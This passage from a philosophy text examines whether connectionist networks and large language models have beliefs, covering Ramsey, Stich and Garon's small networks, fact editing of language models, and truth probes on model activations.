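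Stich thought that we can sometimes keep a theory's posits even when the theory turns out to be false. Ptolemy was wrong about planets and Dalton was wrong about atoms, yet we still believe in both. For Stich, it depends on whether the new theory contains anything we could identify with the old posit. If everything in it seems "deeply and fundamentally different", we should conclude that the posit doesn't exist, though he admitted that this is a judgement call.

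He himself concluded that symbols are like caloric. Someone might believe that the hippie touched the debutante, then change her mind. In a symbolic model, this adds a negation to a separate structure, but in a network it changes weights throughout. Generally, no identifiable group of the network's units represents the proposition both before and after the change.

Smolensky replied that Stich had drawn a strange lesson from the history of heat. The kinetic theory of molecules is the classic case of a lower-level theory vindicating a higher-level one, thermodynamics. Scientists abandoned caloric fluid, but nobody doubts the scientific standing of thermodynamics. He added that when scientists explain a higher-level theory by a lower-level one, things that seemed to be solid substances often turn out to be more abstract, and he expected the same of symbols.

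Smolensky is right about thermodynamics, but Stich's question was about what the theory posits. Thermodynamics survived the loss of caloric, so a defender of beliefs needs to show that they are more like temperature, which was kept, than like caloric. No single molecule has a temperature. In a simple gas, temperature reflects the average energy of the molecules' motion, and a gas that is far from equilibrium may not have any one temperature. People were once wrong about what temperature is, and the concept still has limits, but temperature is real and explains why ice melts. If beliefs are like this, they can be real even though no unit or small group of units carries one of them and some people are in states to which the concept doesn't apply.

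Physicists who accept general relativity still agree with Newtonian mechanics that planets exist and have mass, but they reject its claims that space is absolute and that gravity is a force acting across it. So a theory's being a good approximation does not settle whether its posits exist. One has to consider each posit separately, and folk psychology might turn out to be right about beliefs and wrong about, say, intentions.

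The network part of Stich's argument is weaker than it looked. As we saw with the three-unit network, something in a network may still correspond to a particular content even if weights change throughout the network. McCoy and colleagues' edit to the clever doctor also suggests that at least some networks contain symbol-like parts that an experimenter can move around.

Supporters of moderate eliminative connectionism argue that Smolensky is already committed to saying that symbolic theories are false and that symbols do not exist. They say they differ from him only in expecting better higher-level theories, which do not mention symbols, to gradually replace symbolic ones. The Principle of Approximate Explanation does not help Smolensky here, because it permits scientists to use any higher-level theory that holds approximately, including a new one that is more accurate over a wider range.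 Folk psychology might likewise be a good approximation now and later be replaced by a better one that does not mention beliefs, so a moderatist has to argue that belief talk has some advantage its successors would lack. Clark's view suggests one, since beliefs group people by something they share despite differences in their brains, but another theory might group them more accurately.

Critics have made a similar complaint about "new wave" reductionism. New wave reductionists arrange past cases of theory change along a spectrum. At one end, the old theory carries over almost unchanged and its posits survive. At the other end, little carries over and scientists discard the posits. New wave reductionists predict that folk psychology will end up near the middle and need moderate revision. But the spectrum measures how well two theories match, which is a matter of degree, while existence is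 not, so a place in the middle doesn't mean that a theory's posits half-exist. If the new theory includes nothing that one could call a belief, the revision has eliminated beliefs, and calling it moderate only hides this.

The simplest reply to the collapse objection is that its first version rules out too much. Smolensky thinks that his units and connections are only approximations to what happens among neurons. Robert Van Gulick, another commentator, doubted that anyone should expect an exact and complete formal description of the intuitive processor at any level. If being only approximately described were enough to make something unreal, then units would not exist, and probably neurons would not either. This reply works against the claim that whatever a strictly false theory posits does not exist, but it does not answer Stich, who relied on a deep difference between the old posits and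 the new ones.

Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton, who also commented on Smolensky, argued that a brain might really instantiate a symbolic system even if the best specification of that system is idealized. A clock is supposed to keep time, and one that loses a minute a day is still a clock. This seems right, but only because the inaccurate clock shares enough of the ideal's structure and purpose. A sundial also tells time, but its structure is too different for the same argument to show that it is an inaccurate pendulum clock.

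Another reply is that failing to vindicate a theory does not refute it. Egan thinks it is hard to see how networks could vindicate folk psychology, because patterns of activation have no natural interpretation as relations to structures that carry content. But quantum physics does not vindicate everyday talk about tables either, and few people conclude that there are no tables. The comparison is fair if folk psychology commits people to as little as Egan thinks. If it also committed them to separate inner structures, the absence of those structures would refute it.

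Finally, moderatists could deny that belief reports have to be exact to be true. A guidebook that says France is hexagonal is right by the standards of guidebooks, though not by those of surveyors. Similarly, "she believes that it will rain" might be true if her states and dispositions are close enough to what the sentence suggests. This avoids eliminativism completely, because if the sentence is true, she has a belief. But moderatism then no longer seems distinct from views on which beliefs exist. A moderatist who says this agrees with Schwitzgebel that people have beliefs to the extent that they fit a profile, or with Fodor if there is an identifiable structure behind the profile.

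The objection therefore succeeds against moderatism as a separate answer to whether beliefs exist. "Approximately" describes how well a theory fits, but we still have to decide whether anything in the world is close enough to a belief to count as one. Fictionalists say that nothing is, Dennett and Clark say that something is, and Godfrey-Smith leaves the decision to whoever uses the model.

This objection does not succeed against moderatism as a claim about brains and networks. A moderatist expects to find recurring patterns that shift with context and interfere with one another more when their contents are similar. Experimenters could test this without first agreeing on what the word "belief" refers to.

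## Network experiments on whether beliefs can be stored and changed one at a time

How separate one belief is from another depends partly on how beliefs are stored, and a small network is a good place to study this. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) built two networks to argue that if human memory works similarly, there are no beliefs.

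They start from the claim that folk psychology is committed to propositional modularity. In their version of the story about Henry's nap, he forgets only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He couldn't have had this belief without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators, but once he knows about them, he can apparently gain or lose it without changing his other beliefs.

Beliefs also seem to be separately active. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. He infers that the butler is lying, and either belief could have led him to that conclusion. Ramsey and colleagues think common sense assumes a fact about which belief did, or whether both did. Clouseau might have believed for months that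 the hotel was closed without that belief playing any part in this inference.

Older models of memory fit these assumptions easily. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. An experimenter can delete one node and leave the others intact, and a search of the network can finish without reaching the node for "cats have paws".

### Sixteen propositions in one network

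Ramsey and colleagues wanted a network that did part of the same job without any such nodes. Their Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It had to give an output close to 1 for a true proposition and close to 0 for a false one.

They coded each proposition as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, with eight digits for the subject and eight for the predicate. Dogs were 11000011, cats 11001100 and fish 11110000, so "dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. The table gives the predicate codes, the number of units each switches on, and the correct answers for the sixteen training propositions. A dash marks a combination not used in training.

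| | fur | paws | fleas | legs | scales | fins | gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 00001111 | 00110011 | 00111111 | 00111100 | 00110000 | 00001100 | 00000011 |
| Units on | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dogs | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats | true | true | true | – | – | false | false |
| Fish | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

They trained the network by backpropagation, a standard procedure that works backwards from the error in the output to adjust each connection and bias. A bias is a fixed amount added to the input of a hidden or output unit. They stopped training when the output was consistently above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network has 68 connections and five biases, so all sixteen answers are stored in the same 73 numbers.

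Network A also gave sensible answers to propositions outside the training set. It gave a high output for "cats have legs" and a low one for "cats have scales".

Network B had the same design and training, except for a seventeenth proposition, "fish have eggs", coded as 11110000 11001000. In a semantic network, the extra proposition would be one more node. But the weights of the two networks differed in many places, and Ramsey and colleagues could not identify any part of Network B as its representation of fish having eggs.

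We can't tell how much of the widespread difference in weights between Networks A and B is due to the added proposition about eggs. Networks usually start from random weights, and two of them trained on the same sixteen propositions can easily end up with very different weights. A better experiment would have continued training Network A on the new proposition and compared it with a control network that got the same amount of extra training on the old ones.

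The argument doesn't depend heavily on Network B, though, because even in Network A every answer depends on many weights and each weight helps to produce many answers.

### From the network to the missing beliefs

The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Folk psychology takes beliefs to be separate states with contents, each of which can be active in one episode of thinking and idle in another.
2. Networks like A have no states of this kind.
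3. So nothing in such a network can plausibly be identified with a belief.
4. If such networks are the best models of human memory, then the theory that replaces folk psychology has nothing in it that resembles a belief.
5. When the successor to a theory has nothing like one of its posits, that posit does not exist.
6. So if such networks are the best models of human memory, there are no beliefs.

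Ramsey and colleagues defended only the conditional conclusion that if the models are right, there are no beliefs. They thought it too early to say whether the models were right, and they expected network critics such as Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the argument and conclude from it that the models must be wrong, since there obviously are beliefs.

They also restrict the argument to networks that meet three conditions. The network must store information in a widely distributed way, its hidden units must have no natural interpretation as symbols, and its designers must offer it as a model of thinking. A network offered as a model of how the brain implements some other psychological theory does not compete with that theory, so it gives no reason to deny that beliefs exist.

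Some objections were about whether networks like A could be serious models of memory. Dennett and others doubted that a network could learn thousands of propositions, but language models have since made that doubt look dated. Another objection was that people can learn a fact by hearing it once, whereas Network A would need retraining. Ramsey and colleagues did not need to answer these objections, because their conditional could be true even if no such model is right. The objection about learning is still interesting, because a language model can use a fact given in its prompt, such as where the keys are, without any change to its weights. New information in such a system may start out as a pattern of activation, even if most of what the system stores is in its weights.

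The fifth step raises the problem about reference that later led Stich to reject the argument. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich (1994) says he is not convinced that the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think about them, and cites *Do Connectionist Minds Have Beliefs?*, a reply to Clark and Smolensky that he wrote with Ted Warfield. If the existence of beliefs doesn't depend on this, even a real conflict between networks and common sense would not be enough to show that beliefs don't exist.

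### What the network had to learn

The second step is the claim that networks like A contain no separate states with contents. Whether this is true of the network Ramsey and colleagues trained depends on what it learned, and the codes they used allow a surprisingly simple solution.

Hidden units of some kind are necessary. If the input units were connected directly to the output unit, no choice of weights could put the true propositions "dogs have fleas" and "fish have fins" above a threshold and the false propositions "fish have fleas" and "dogs have fins" below it. Taken together, the two true propositions switch on exactly the same input units as the two false ones, so the total input to the output unit, added up over each pair, would be the same for both pairs.

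But two hidden units would be enough. In the table, everything true of dogs and cats has a code with at least four units on, and everything true of fish has a code with two. The code for eggs has three. The third input unit is on for fish and off for dogs and cats. One hidden unit could switch on when the third input unit is off and at least four predicate units are on. The other could switch on when the third input unit is on and at most three predicate units are on. If the output unit responds to either, the network gets all seventeen propositions right, as well as the questions about cats' legs and cats' scales.

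Backpropagation may not have found this solution, but it shows that a network can pass the test with one rule for mammals and one for fish, without storing sixteen items. Each hidden unit has a fairly plain interpretation. In such a network, the lack of a separate part for "dogs have fur" would have little to do with a new form of storage. A person who knows that mammals have fur might also have no separate record of the fact about dogs, and few people would conclude that she doesn't believe dogs have fur.

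The simple network can also illustrate forgetting. To make it stop accepting "dogs have fur" without changing its other answers, an experimenter can add a third hidden unit that has a strong negative connection to the output and switches on only when the codes for dogs and fur occur together. One such unit adds up input units 7, 13, 14, 15 and 16, subtracts units 11 and 12, and switches on if the total is above 4.5. "Dogs have fur" gives 5, "cats have fur" gives 4, and "dogs have fleas" gives 3. None of the other training propositions gives more than 4.

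By adding an exception, she has changed one answer without changing any other, although the network never had a separate state for that answer. An isolated change like this is evidence that a system *can* treat a proposition separately, but poor evidence that it did so before the change. The same problem comes up with language models.

### Activation patterns and dispositions

Some philosophers thought that Network A might store beliefs separately in a hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues had missed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that nobody could find the sentence by inspection, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out such a code in Network A and that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument, but they think that critics have to give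 some reason to expect one.

Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, among others, suggested that the code is in the activations of the hidden units. When "dogs have fur" is the input, the four hidden units in Network A take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These values define a point in a four-dimensional space, and other propositions have other points. The belief that dogs have fur could then be the point for "dogs have fur".

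Ramsey and colleagues answer that people have many standing beliefs at once and keep them for years. A network can have only one pattern of activation at a time, and that pattern lasts only while the network is processing the input that produced it.

A further difficulty is that "Fish have fleas" also produces a pattern over the hidden units, even though the network gives it a low output. The pattern therefore represents the proposition as an input, whether or not the network classifies it as true. At most, it is like *considering* that fish have fleas. An account of belief would also have to include what the rest of the network does with the pattern.

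Stich raises a related puzzle about Clark's talk of representation in networks. Activation patterns change gradually during training, so it is unclear when a pattern starts to represent something. If a pattern represents its object better with more training, then representation comes in degrees, whereas the language of thought hypothesis does not treat it that way. Moderatists would accept degrees, but they would have to explain what the degrees measure.

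Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested that a belief could be a network's disposition to produce a certain pattern whenever it gets a certain input. This is closer to the ordinary idea of a standing belief. The disposition persists while the network is idle, just as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even when there is no water nearby, and a network can have many such dispositions at once.

Ramsey and colleagues reply that these dispositions last long enough but are not separate causes. If Clouseau's memory were like Network A, his belief that the hotel is closed would be a disposition to react in a certain way to "the hotel is closed". Because the same weights underlie all his dispositions, it's unclear what it would mean for that one to play a part in his reaction to "the butler is lying", or to play no part while the one about the train causes the reaction.

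This is a good reply to the proposal as it stands, but it depends partly on how little Network A does. The network classifies one proposition at a time. It never draws a conclusion from two stored facts, so it cannot draw one from the facts about the hotel rather than those about the train. A fair test of the Clouseau example needs a network that makes inferences.

Egan also points out that rival theories don't treat all beliefs alike. Supporters of the language of thought say that people store a core of beliefs explicitly and are merely disposed to produce the others. If they can treat these two groups differently, defenders of networks can also give separate accounts of standing beliefs and beliefs in use.

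### Are distributed states separate causes?

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, question an assumption they attribute to Ramsey and colleagues, that if the nodes and connections encoding one representation are causally active, then so is every other representation they encode. They offer a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which someone can add or delete a single representation.

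The three-unit network about rain and the car makes the issue easy to see. Its weights were the sum of what it had learned about rain, (1/9, 2/9, 2/9), and about the car, (−2/9, −1/9, 2/9). When the input is the pattern for rain, (1, 2, 2), every connection is active. What it learned about rain contributes

$$\frac{(1)(1)+(2)(2)+(2)(2)}{9}=1$$

to the output, while what it learned about the car contributes

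$$\frac{(-2)(1)+(-1)(2)+(2)(2)}{9}=0.$$

So the two items share every connection, and yet only one of them makes a difference to the output.

An eliminativist can object that the contribution from the car is not idle. It changes what passes along all three connections, but the changes happen to cancel out. Similarly, two people pushing equally hard on opposite sides of a door are both exerting force, even though the door doesn't move. When people allow that Clouseau's belief about the hotel was idle, they presumably mean that he didn't use it at all.

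It's not clear that common sense distinguishes these cases, because people know nothing about what happens along the connections. They care about whether the belief made a difference to the conclusion, and here the item about the car made none. The network is a good counterexample to the claim that shared connections *always* make separate causal roles impossible.

It works less well as a defence of beliefs in general. When the two patterns are similar, as in the second version of the network, what the network learned about the car removes most of its response to rain. We can still work out which item did what, but the answer is no longer the one common sense would give. The sum also works only because the output unit adds up its inputs. Hidden units like those in Network A respond nonlinearly, so the effect of one stored item depends on the others, and there may be no unique way to divide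 the output among them.

A second worry is that we need information from outside the network to say that it holds two *stored items*. Its final weights are (−1/9, 1/9, 4/9). Storing the single pattern (−1, 1, 4) with the same rule would produce the same weights, so we can't tell from the weights which history occurred. The weights do determine how the network responds to rain and to the car, so it has two definite dispositions.

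Haybron (2000) argues in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks* that any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by particular stored data comes from superposition, not distribution. This seems right. If a network spread each proposition over ten units and no two propositions shared a unit, storage would be distributed, but an experimenter could still delete the propositions one by one.

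Clark proposed a way to tell which beliefs caused an action without finding a separate state for each belief. As Stich describes it, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would still have dialled if he had never believed that cats have fur. By this test, only the first belief caused the call, however mixed up the two are in storage.

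Stich uses the example of Clouseau to show what is wrong with Clark's test. Suppose Clouseau inferred from his belief about the train that the butler was lying. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train did not cause his conclusion. Such cases are common because people often have several reasons that are each sufficient for a conclusion.

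One could repair the test by asking what Clouseau would have concluded if he had lacked the belief about the train and the belief about the hotel had stayed idle. But that assumes a belief can stay idle while others are active, which Ramsey and colleagues deny about networks like A. Clark's test works well when there is only one reason, but when there are several, it gives no independent support for the claim that they are separate causes.

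### Do networks like these share anything?

Ramsey and colleagues give another argument, which they owe to Fodor. If people hear that a policeman arrested a hippie, many will remember that he did. Psychologists treat this as a lawlike generalization about everyone who remembers the arrest, however different they are otherwise. Philosophers call a predicate "projectable" if it can appear in such generalizations. If folk psychology is right, "believes that dogs have fur" should be projectable.

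Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, as would countless other networks trained on a few more or a few fewer propositions. Ramsey and colleagues claim that these networks share no feature that a theory of networks could describe and use in its laws, and that such a theory would therefore treat them as a chaotic collection rather than a kind.

Smolensky replied in *On the projectable predicates of connectionist psychology* (1991), which he subtitled "A case for belief". It is easy to find something that all these networks share. Write $y(w, x)$ for the output of a network with weights and biases $w$ when its input is $x$. Then every network of this design that stores the information about dogs satisfies

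$$y(w,\;11000011\,00001111)>0.9.$$

This condition picks out a region in a 73-dimensional space of possible weights, and it mentions only weights, inputs and outputs.

The inequality mostly restates the fact that the network gives the right answer. To be useful in a science, the region should also support other predictions, such as which new propositions the network will classify as true or what it will do after further training. Networks A and B might well be alike in those ways, because both had to learn the same contrast between mammals and fish. Ramsey and colleagues trained two networks, but one could test this by training a few thousand and comparing them.

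### What common sense requires

Egan accepts something close to propositional modularity but denies that it requires separate structures in the network, and her sickle-cell gene example showed why. She adds that Ramsey and colleagues' argument, as she reconstructs it, requires them to show that distributed representations don't affect what the network does, which they don't try to show.

Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, presents the eliminativist with a dilemma. On a weak reading of propositional modularity, something in the head must implement separate beliefs, as paper transactions implement an exchange of money. A network might do this as well as anything else, so this reading is too weak to support the eliminativist's argument. On a strong reading, the machinery itself must consist of separate sentences with parts. Distributed networks would then conflict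 with common sense, but Bogdan finds no evidence that common sense requires anything so specific. He adds that introspection shows him mostly loose, barely formulated ideas in his own spontaneous thinking, which would strongly favor connectionism if it were evidence about architecture.

The dilemma seems too quick, because it overlooks a requirement between its two options. People care which of several reasons someone acted on. An employer who dismisses a pregnant worker may have believed both that she was often late and that her leave would be expensive, and a tribunal may have to decide which belief led him to dismiss her. It doesn't need a theory of how his brain stores beliefs to do this. But if there were never any fact about which belief was responsible, the tribunal's question would have no answer.

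Clark accepts that particular beliefs must be identifiable as causes in some sense. Otherwise he follows Dennett, who holds that a system is a believer if its behaviour is reliably and richly predictable from the intentional stance. Clark adds two requirements to exclude systems such as a robot that looks up its responses in a gigantic table. A believer must be able to judge that she has misapplied a concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve that concept. Stich objects that his cat surely can't judge that it has misapplied a concept, yet his family would insist that it does have beliefs.

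More generally, Stich criticizes philosophers, including himself, for making confident claims about what "the folk" think without finding out. If the debate depends on what people think a belief is, somebody has to ask them. Psychologists discovered that people's everyday ideas about how objects move are quite surprising, and there is no reason to expect everyday ideas about belief to be any easier to discover by reflection alone.

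### Editing one fact in a language model

Experimenters can now try something like Henry's nap on networks that store far more than sixteen propositions. Using a technique called fact editing, they change some of a language model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, and then check what else has changed. For example, they might try to make a model treat the Louvre as being in Madrid.

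The experimenter tries to locate the part of the model on which the current answer depends. In an early and influential study, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues added noise to the model's representation of the subject's name, so that the model stopped giving the right answer. They then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which restorations brought the answer back. The most important places were in the middle layers, at the last part of the subject's name.

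*Alter.* Meng and colleagues treated a matrix of weights in one of those layers as a memory. An input pattern $k$, the key, stands for something like "the Louvre", and the matrix $W$ turns it into an output pattern, which leads the rest of the model to "Paris". The experimenter works out an output pattern $v^*$ that leads to "Madrid" instead. The smallest change to the matrix that produces it is

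$$W' = W + \frac{(v^*-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

This is nearly the rule from the three-unit network, except that it stores a correction to the current output. Meng and colleagues used a refined version that accounts for the other keys the layer typically receives, so that the outputs for those keys change less.

A test of an edit should measure whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit and to paraphrases of it, whether its answers about unrelated facts stay the same, and whether its answers about anything that follows from the new fact change.

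With the simple rule, an edit's effect on another prompt depends on how much that prompt's key overlaps with the edited key. The table uses invented overlaps and keys of length 1. A score of 1 means a firm old answer, −1 means a firm new one, and the sign determines which answer the model gives. The edit moves the original prompt's score from 1 to −1, so it lowers every other prompt's score by twice that prompt's overlap.

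| Prompt | Overlap | Score after the edit | Answer | Correct answer if the Louvre is in Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Louvre is in the city of | 1 | −1 | Madrid | Madrid |
| To visit the Louvre, book a hotel in | 0.9 | −0.8 | Madrid | Madrid |
| The Musée d'Orsay is in the city of | 0.3 | 0.4 | Paris | Paris |
| The country where the Louvre stands is | 0.2 | 0.6 | France | Spain |

This edit does well on the first three measures but fails on the last, because the change spreads to prompts with similar keys, whereas a change of belief should spread to whatever follows from it. The answer about the country needed to change, but that question has a smaller overlap than the one about the Musée d'Orsay, whose answer needed to stay the same. No single adjustment to the size of the edit could therefore fix both answers.

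Repeated edits make the side effects worse. Suppose the Panthéon's key overlaps by 0.3 with those of both museums, and the experimenter now edits the model to place the Panthéon in Madrid as well. The first edit has already lowered the Panthéon's score to 0.4, so the second has to lower it by another 1.4. The second edit also lowers the Musée d'Orsay's score by 0.42, from 0.4 to −0.02. The model now places the Musée d'Orsay in Madrid too, although neither edit was large enough to cause this alone.

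An experimenter can protect what the network stores about the Musée d'Orsay by removing the part of the edit that overlaps with the museum's key. But she has to know which facts to protect, and in a layer with $d$ inputs, she can perfectly protect at most $d-1$ independent patterns and still make a change.

Early experiments on real models found failures on the fourth measure. Roi Cohen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), found that the leading editing methods of the time often failed to make the further changes that an edit implied. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without altering any weights, worked better. Results from that period cover particular methods and fairly small models, so they do not establish the limits of editing.

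Another result from 2023 affects how to interpret even a successful edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and colleagues compared where tracing located a fact with where edits to that fact worked best. The traced location was almost useless for predicting which layer to edit, although one would expect the two to match.

This makes sense if some edits work like the exception in the network about dogs. In that network, the experimenter left the old rule in place and added a unit that overrode it for one proposition. An edit to a language model might leave whatever produced "Paris" untouched and add something elsewhere that produces "Madrid" when the prompt mentions the Louvre. The edit would then succeed without the experimenter having found the old belief, if there was one.

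### What clean and messy edits would show

A clean edit would change the chosen fact, its paraphrases and its consequences, and nothing else. If experimenters could do this for most facts in a large distributed network, that would be strong evidence against the second step of Ramsey and colleagues' argument. They conceded that a hidden code with separate propositions would undermine their argument. Eliminativists could still reply that the edits had created the separate structures. To answer them, an experimenter would have to show that the fact depended on the edited structure before she changed it. She could, for instance, suppress that structure in the original model and check that the old answer disappeared along with everything that relied on it.

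The fourth measure is the most important one for implementationalists, because they expect a belief's effects to have a common cause. Changing the structure behind "the Louvre is in Paris" should also affect answers about which country the Louvre is in, which river is nearest and how to get there from the Prado. An edit that affects only sentences closely resembling the original prompt looks more like a change in verbal habit than a change in belief. Researchers can check for this partly by reading the model's internal activations instead of relying on its output.

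But failed inferences are not always evidence against separate beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues themselves note that Henry might believe that the keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom. Propositional modularity allows someone to change one belief and overlook what follows from it, and a model that places the Louvre in both Madrid and France could be doing the same. We would expect a person to resolve the inconsistency once somebody pointed it out. An experimenter could therefore put both answers in one prompt and see which, if either, the model revises. If it keeps reverting to France and then to Paris, the edit has probably not replaced much of the original information.

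Edits that damage unrelated facts would support eliminativism only if the damage came from how the network stores information, since a crude edit can damage unrelated facts even when each fact is stored separately. Eliminativists need the damage to persist as editing methods improve. They would also have to explain how the network's way of storing information produces it. For example, the stored facts might overlap so much that no edit could change one without damaging others.

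Fact editing would also let moderatists test whether overlap predicts where belief talk fails. Suppose an edit to the Louvre's location changes the model's answers about the Musée d'Orsay more than those about the Prado, and those about the Prado more than those about the boiling point of water, in roughly the predicted amounts. Then "the model stores the fact that the Louvre is in Paris" would be an approximation with known errors. If edits disturbed other facts regardless of overlap, moderatists could no longer use overlap to predict where belief talk is accurate.

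## Reading contents from a language model's activations

Fact editing changes a model's weights, but researchers can also record its activations while it processes a prompt. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, agrees with Egan that standing beliefs would be in the weights and current judgements in the activations. So a method that reads activations can at best find what a model takes to be true about a subject while it processes a sentence on that subject.

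### Training a truth probe

A language model represents each token of a text (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) as a long list of numbers, which it revises over a series of layers. In most language models, a token's list can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The full stop is therefore the first token whose list can contain information about the whole sentence, and researchers usually examine that list.

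Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, did this with two Llama and two Gemma models. They used sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", each with a label saying whether it was true. In their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the full stop has 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers. For each layer they trained a probe to predict the label from those numbers:

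$$p(\text{true})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(h-\mu)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $\mu$ is the average of these lists over the training sentences, and $w$ is a list of 4,096 weights that training adjusts. The probe classifies a sentence as true if $w\cdot(h-\mu)$ is positive. Researchers call $w$ a "truth direction" because the probability that the probe assigns to "true" goes up as the activations move along it.

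Poulis and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A probe that scores 0 ranks every false sentence above every true one, so it separates the two groups but labels them backwards.

A high score shows that the activations contain information that correlates with the labels. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes such a probe as a way to tell whether the model "believes" a statement. But the labels record whether the statement is true, not whether the model believes it. Researchers also need statements that nobody disputes, and in such data truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, being believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by scientists (Herrmann and Levinstein, *Standards for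 Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024). A probe could detect any of these instead and score just as well.

Even a direction in the model's activations that tracked truth perfectly might have no effect on what the model does next.

### Negations and harder questions

In earlier experiments, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" to the data for a well-known set of probes. The probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would give.

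Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain sentences about cities and found that how well they worked on negated sentences depended on the layer. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on plain sentences. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they consistently scored false sentences as more likely to be true than true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

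The sentences themselves suggest why. Each one has two properties that a probe might detect:

| Sentence | Is it true? | Do the city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | no |

In plain sentences, truth and match always go together, so training cannot separate them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early layer represents truth as 0.5 and falsehood as −0.5, and a match as 2 and a mismatch as −2. A probe trained on plain sentences will weight truth and match in the proportion 0.5 to 2. "Paris is not in Australia" has the activations (0.5, −2), so its score is 0.25 − 4 = −3.75, and the probe classifies it as false. If a later layer represents truth by ±2 and match by ±0.5, a probe trained the same way gives the sentence a score of +3.75 and classifies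 it as true. If a layer represented truth and match equally strongly, the score would be 0.

Poulis and colleagues found that in layer 7, a direction that separates true from false sentences but reverses when they are negated accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth. A direction that works the same way on plain and negated sentences accounted for about 0.1. In layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and in the middle layers the direction that works on both accounted for more. The probes in early layers seem to have detected that Paris and France belong together, an association the model can encode without evaluating the sentence. Someone who tested only plain sentences would have reported a nearly perfect truth direction in layer 4.

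On harder tasks, truth became readable only in later layers. These tasks included the sentence "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" and equations with up to three operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for factual recall and break down when the model has to compute and store intermediate results.

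This breakdown could occur because the model has no truth direction for hard tasks, or because it has one but gets the answer wrong. For example, a model that miscounts the German cities may take a false sentence to be true. A perfect probe for its beliefs would then classify the sentence as true, which would count as an error in the AUROC score because the sentence is labelled false. Comparing the probe's outputs with the model's own answers would help to tell the two causes apart, although Poulis and colleagues cite work in which the outputs and answers sometimes differ.

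They also found that telling a model to assess whether a statement is correct changed the truth directions and could make probes transfer better to factual statements. This is perhaps not surprising, since someone who reads a page for spelling mistakes may not notice false claims in it.

Studies differ widely on how well probes transfer. According to Poulis and colleagues, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found strong transfer between statements and simple logical variations on them, but weaker transfer to general-knowledge questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task often failed on others. The truth directions for different domains were orthogonal, so a score along one did not predict a score along another. Transfer improves when researchers train a single probe on many tasks, and one group used more than 40 datasets. Varied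 training might isolate a common truth signal in the model, or the probe might be combining dozens of separate signals, like Olah's probe for red.

### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that a representation in a language model should meet to count as belief-like:

- *Accuracy*: what researchers read from it should mostly be true, on questions where they expect the model to know the answer.
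- *Coherence*: the readings should be consistent with one another, including across negations, combinations and rephrasings.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model should use the representation as one uses a belief when it determines its output.

All four come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none is enough alone. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not give high probability to both "the number is even" and "the number is odd". However, many things besides belief are coherent. The sentences that would be true in some other possible world are also consistent with each other, so a method that looked only for consistency could find those instead of the model's beliefs.

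The probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct do well on some of these requirements. They are accurate about cities. Probes from early layers fail on coherence because they give the wrong verdict whenever "not" is added to a statement, but probes from the middle layers pass at least that test. The results on uniformity are mixed. Arithmetic requires a later layer, but Herrmann and Levinstein would not count that as a failure if researchers could work out beforehand which layer to use. A person also has to consider A and then B before she can judge "A and B". But researchers don't yet have a rule for choosing the layer, and the poor results on longer problems count against uniformity.

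The fourth requirement is different because an AUROC score cannot show that a model uses what a probe reads. To test this, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023), who asked a model whether statements were true or false and changed the part of its activations that seemed to represent truth. If such changes systematically lead the model to the wrong answer, that is good evidence that the model was using that part of its activations.

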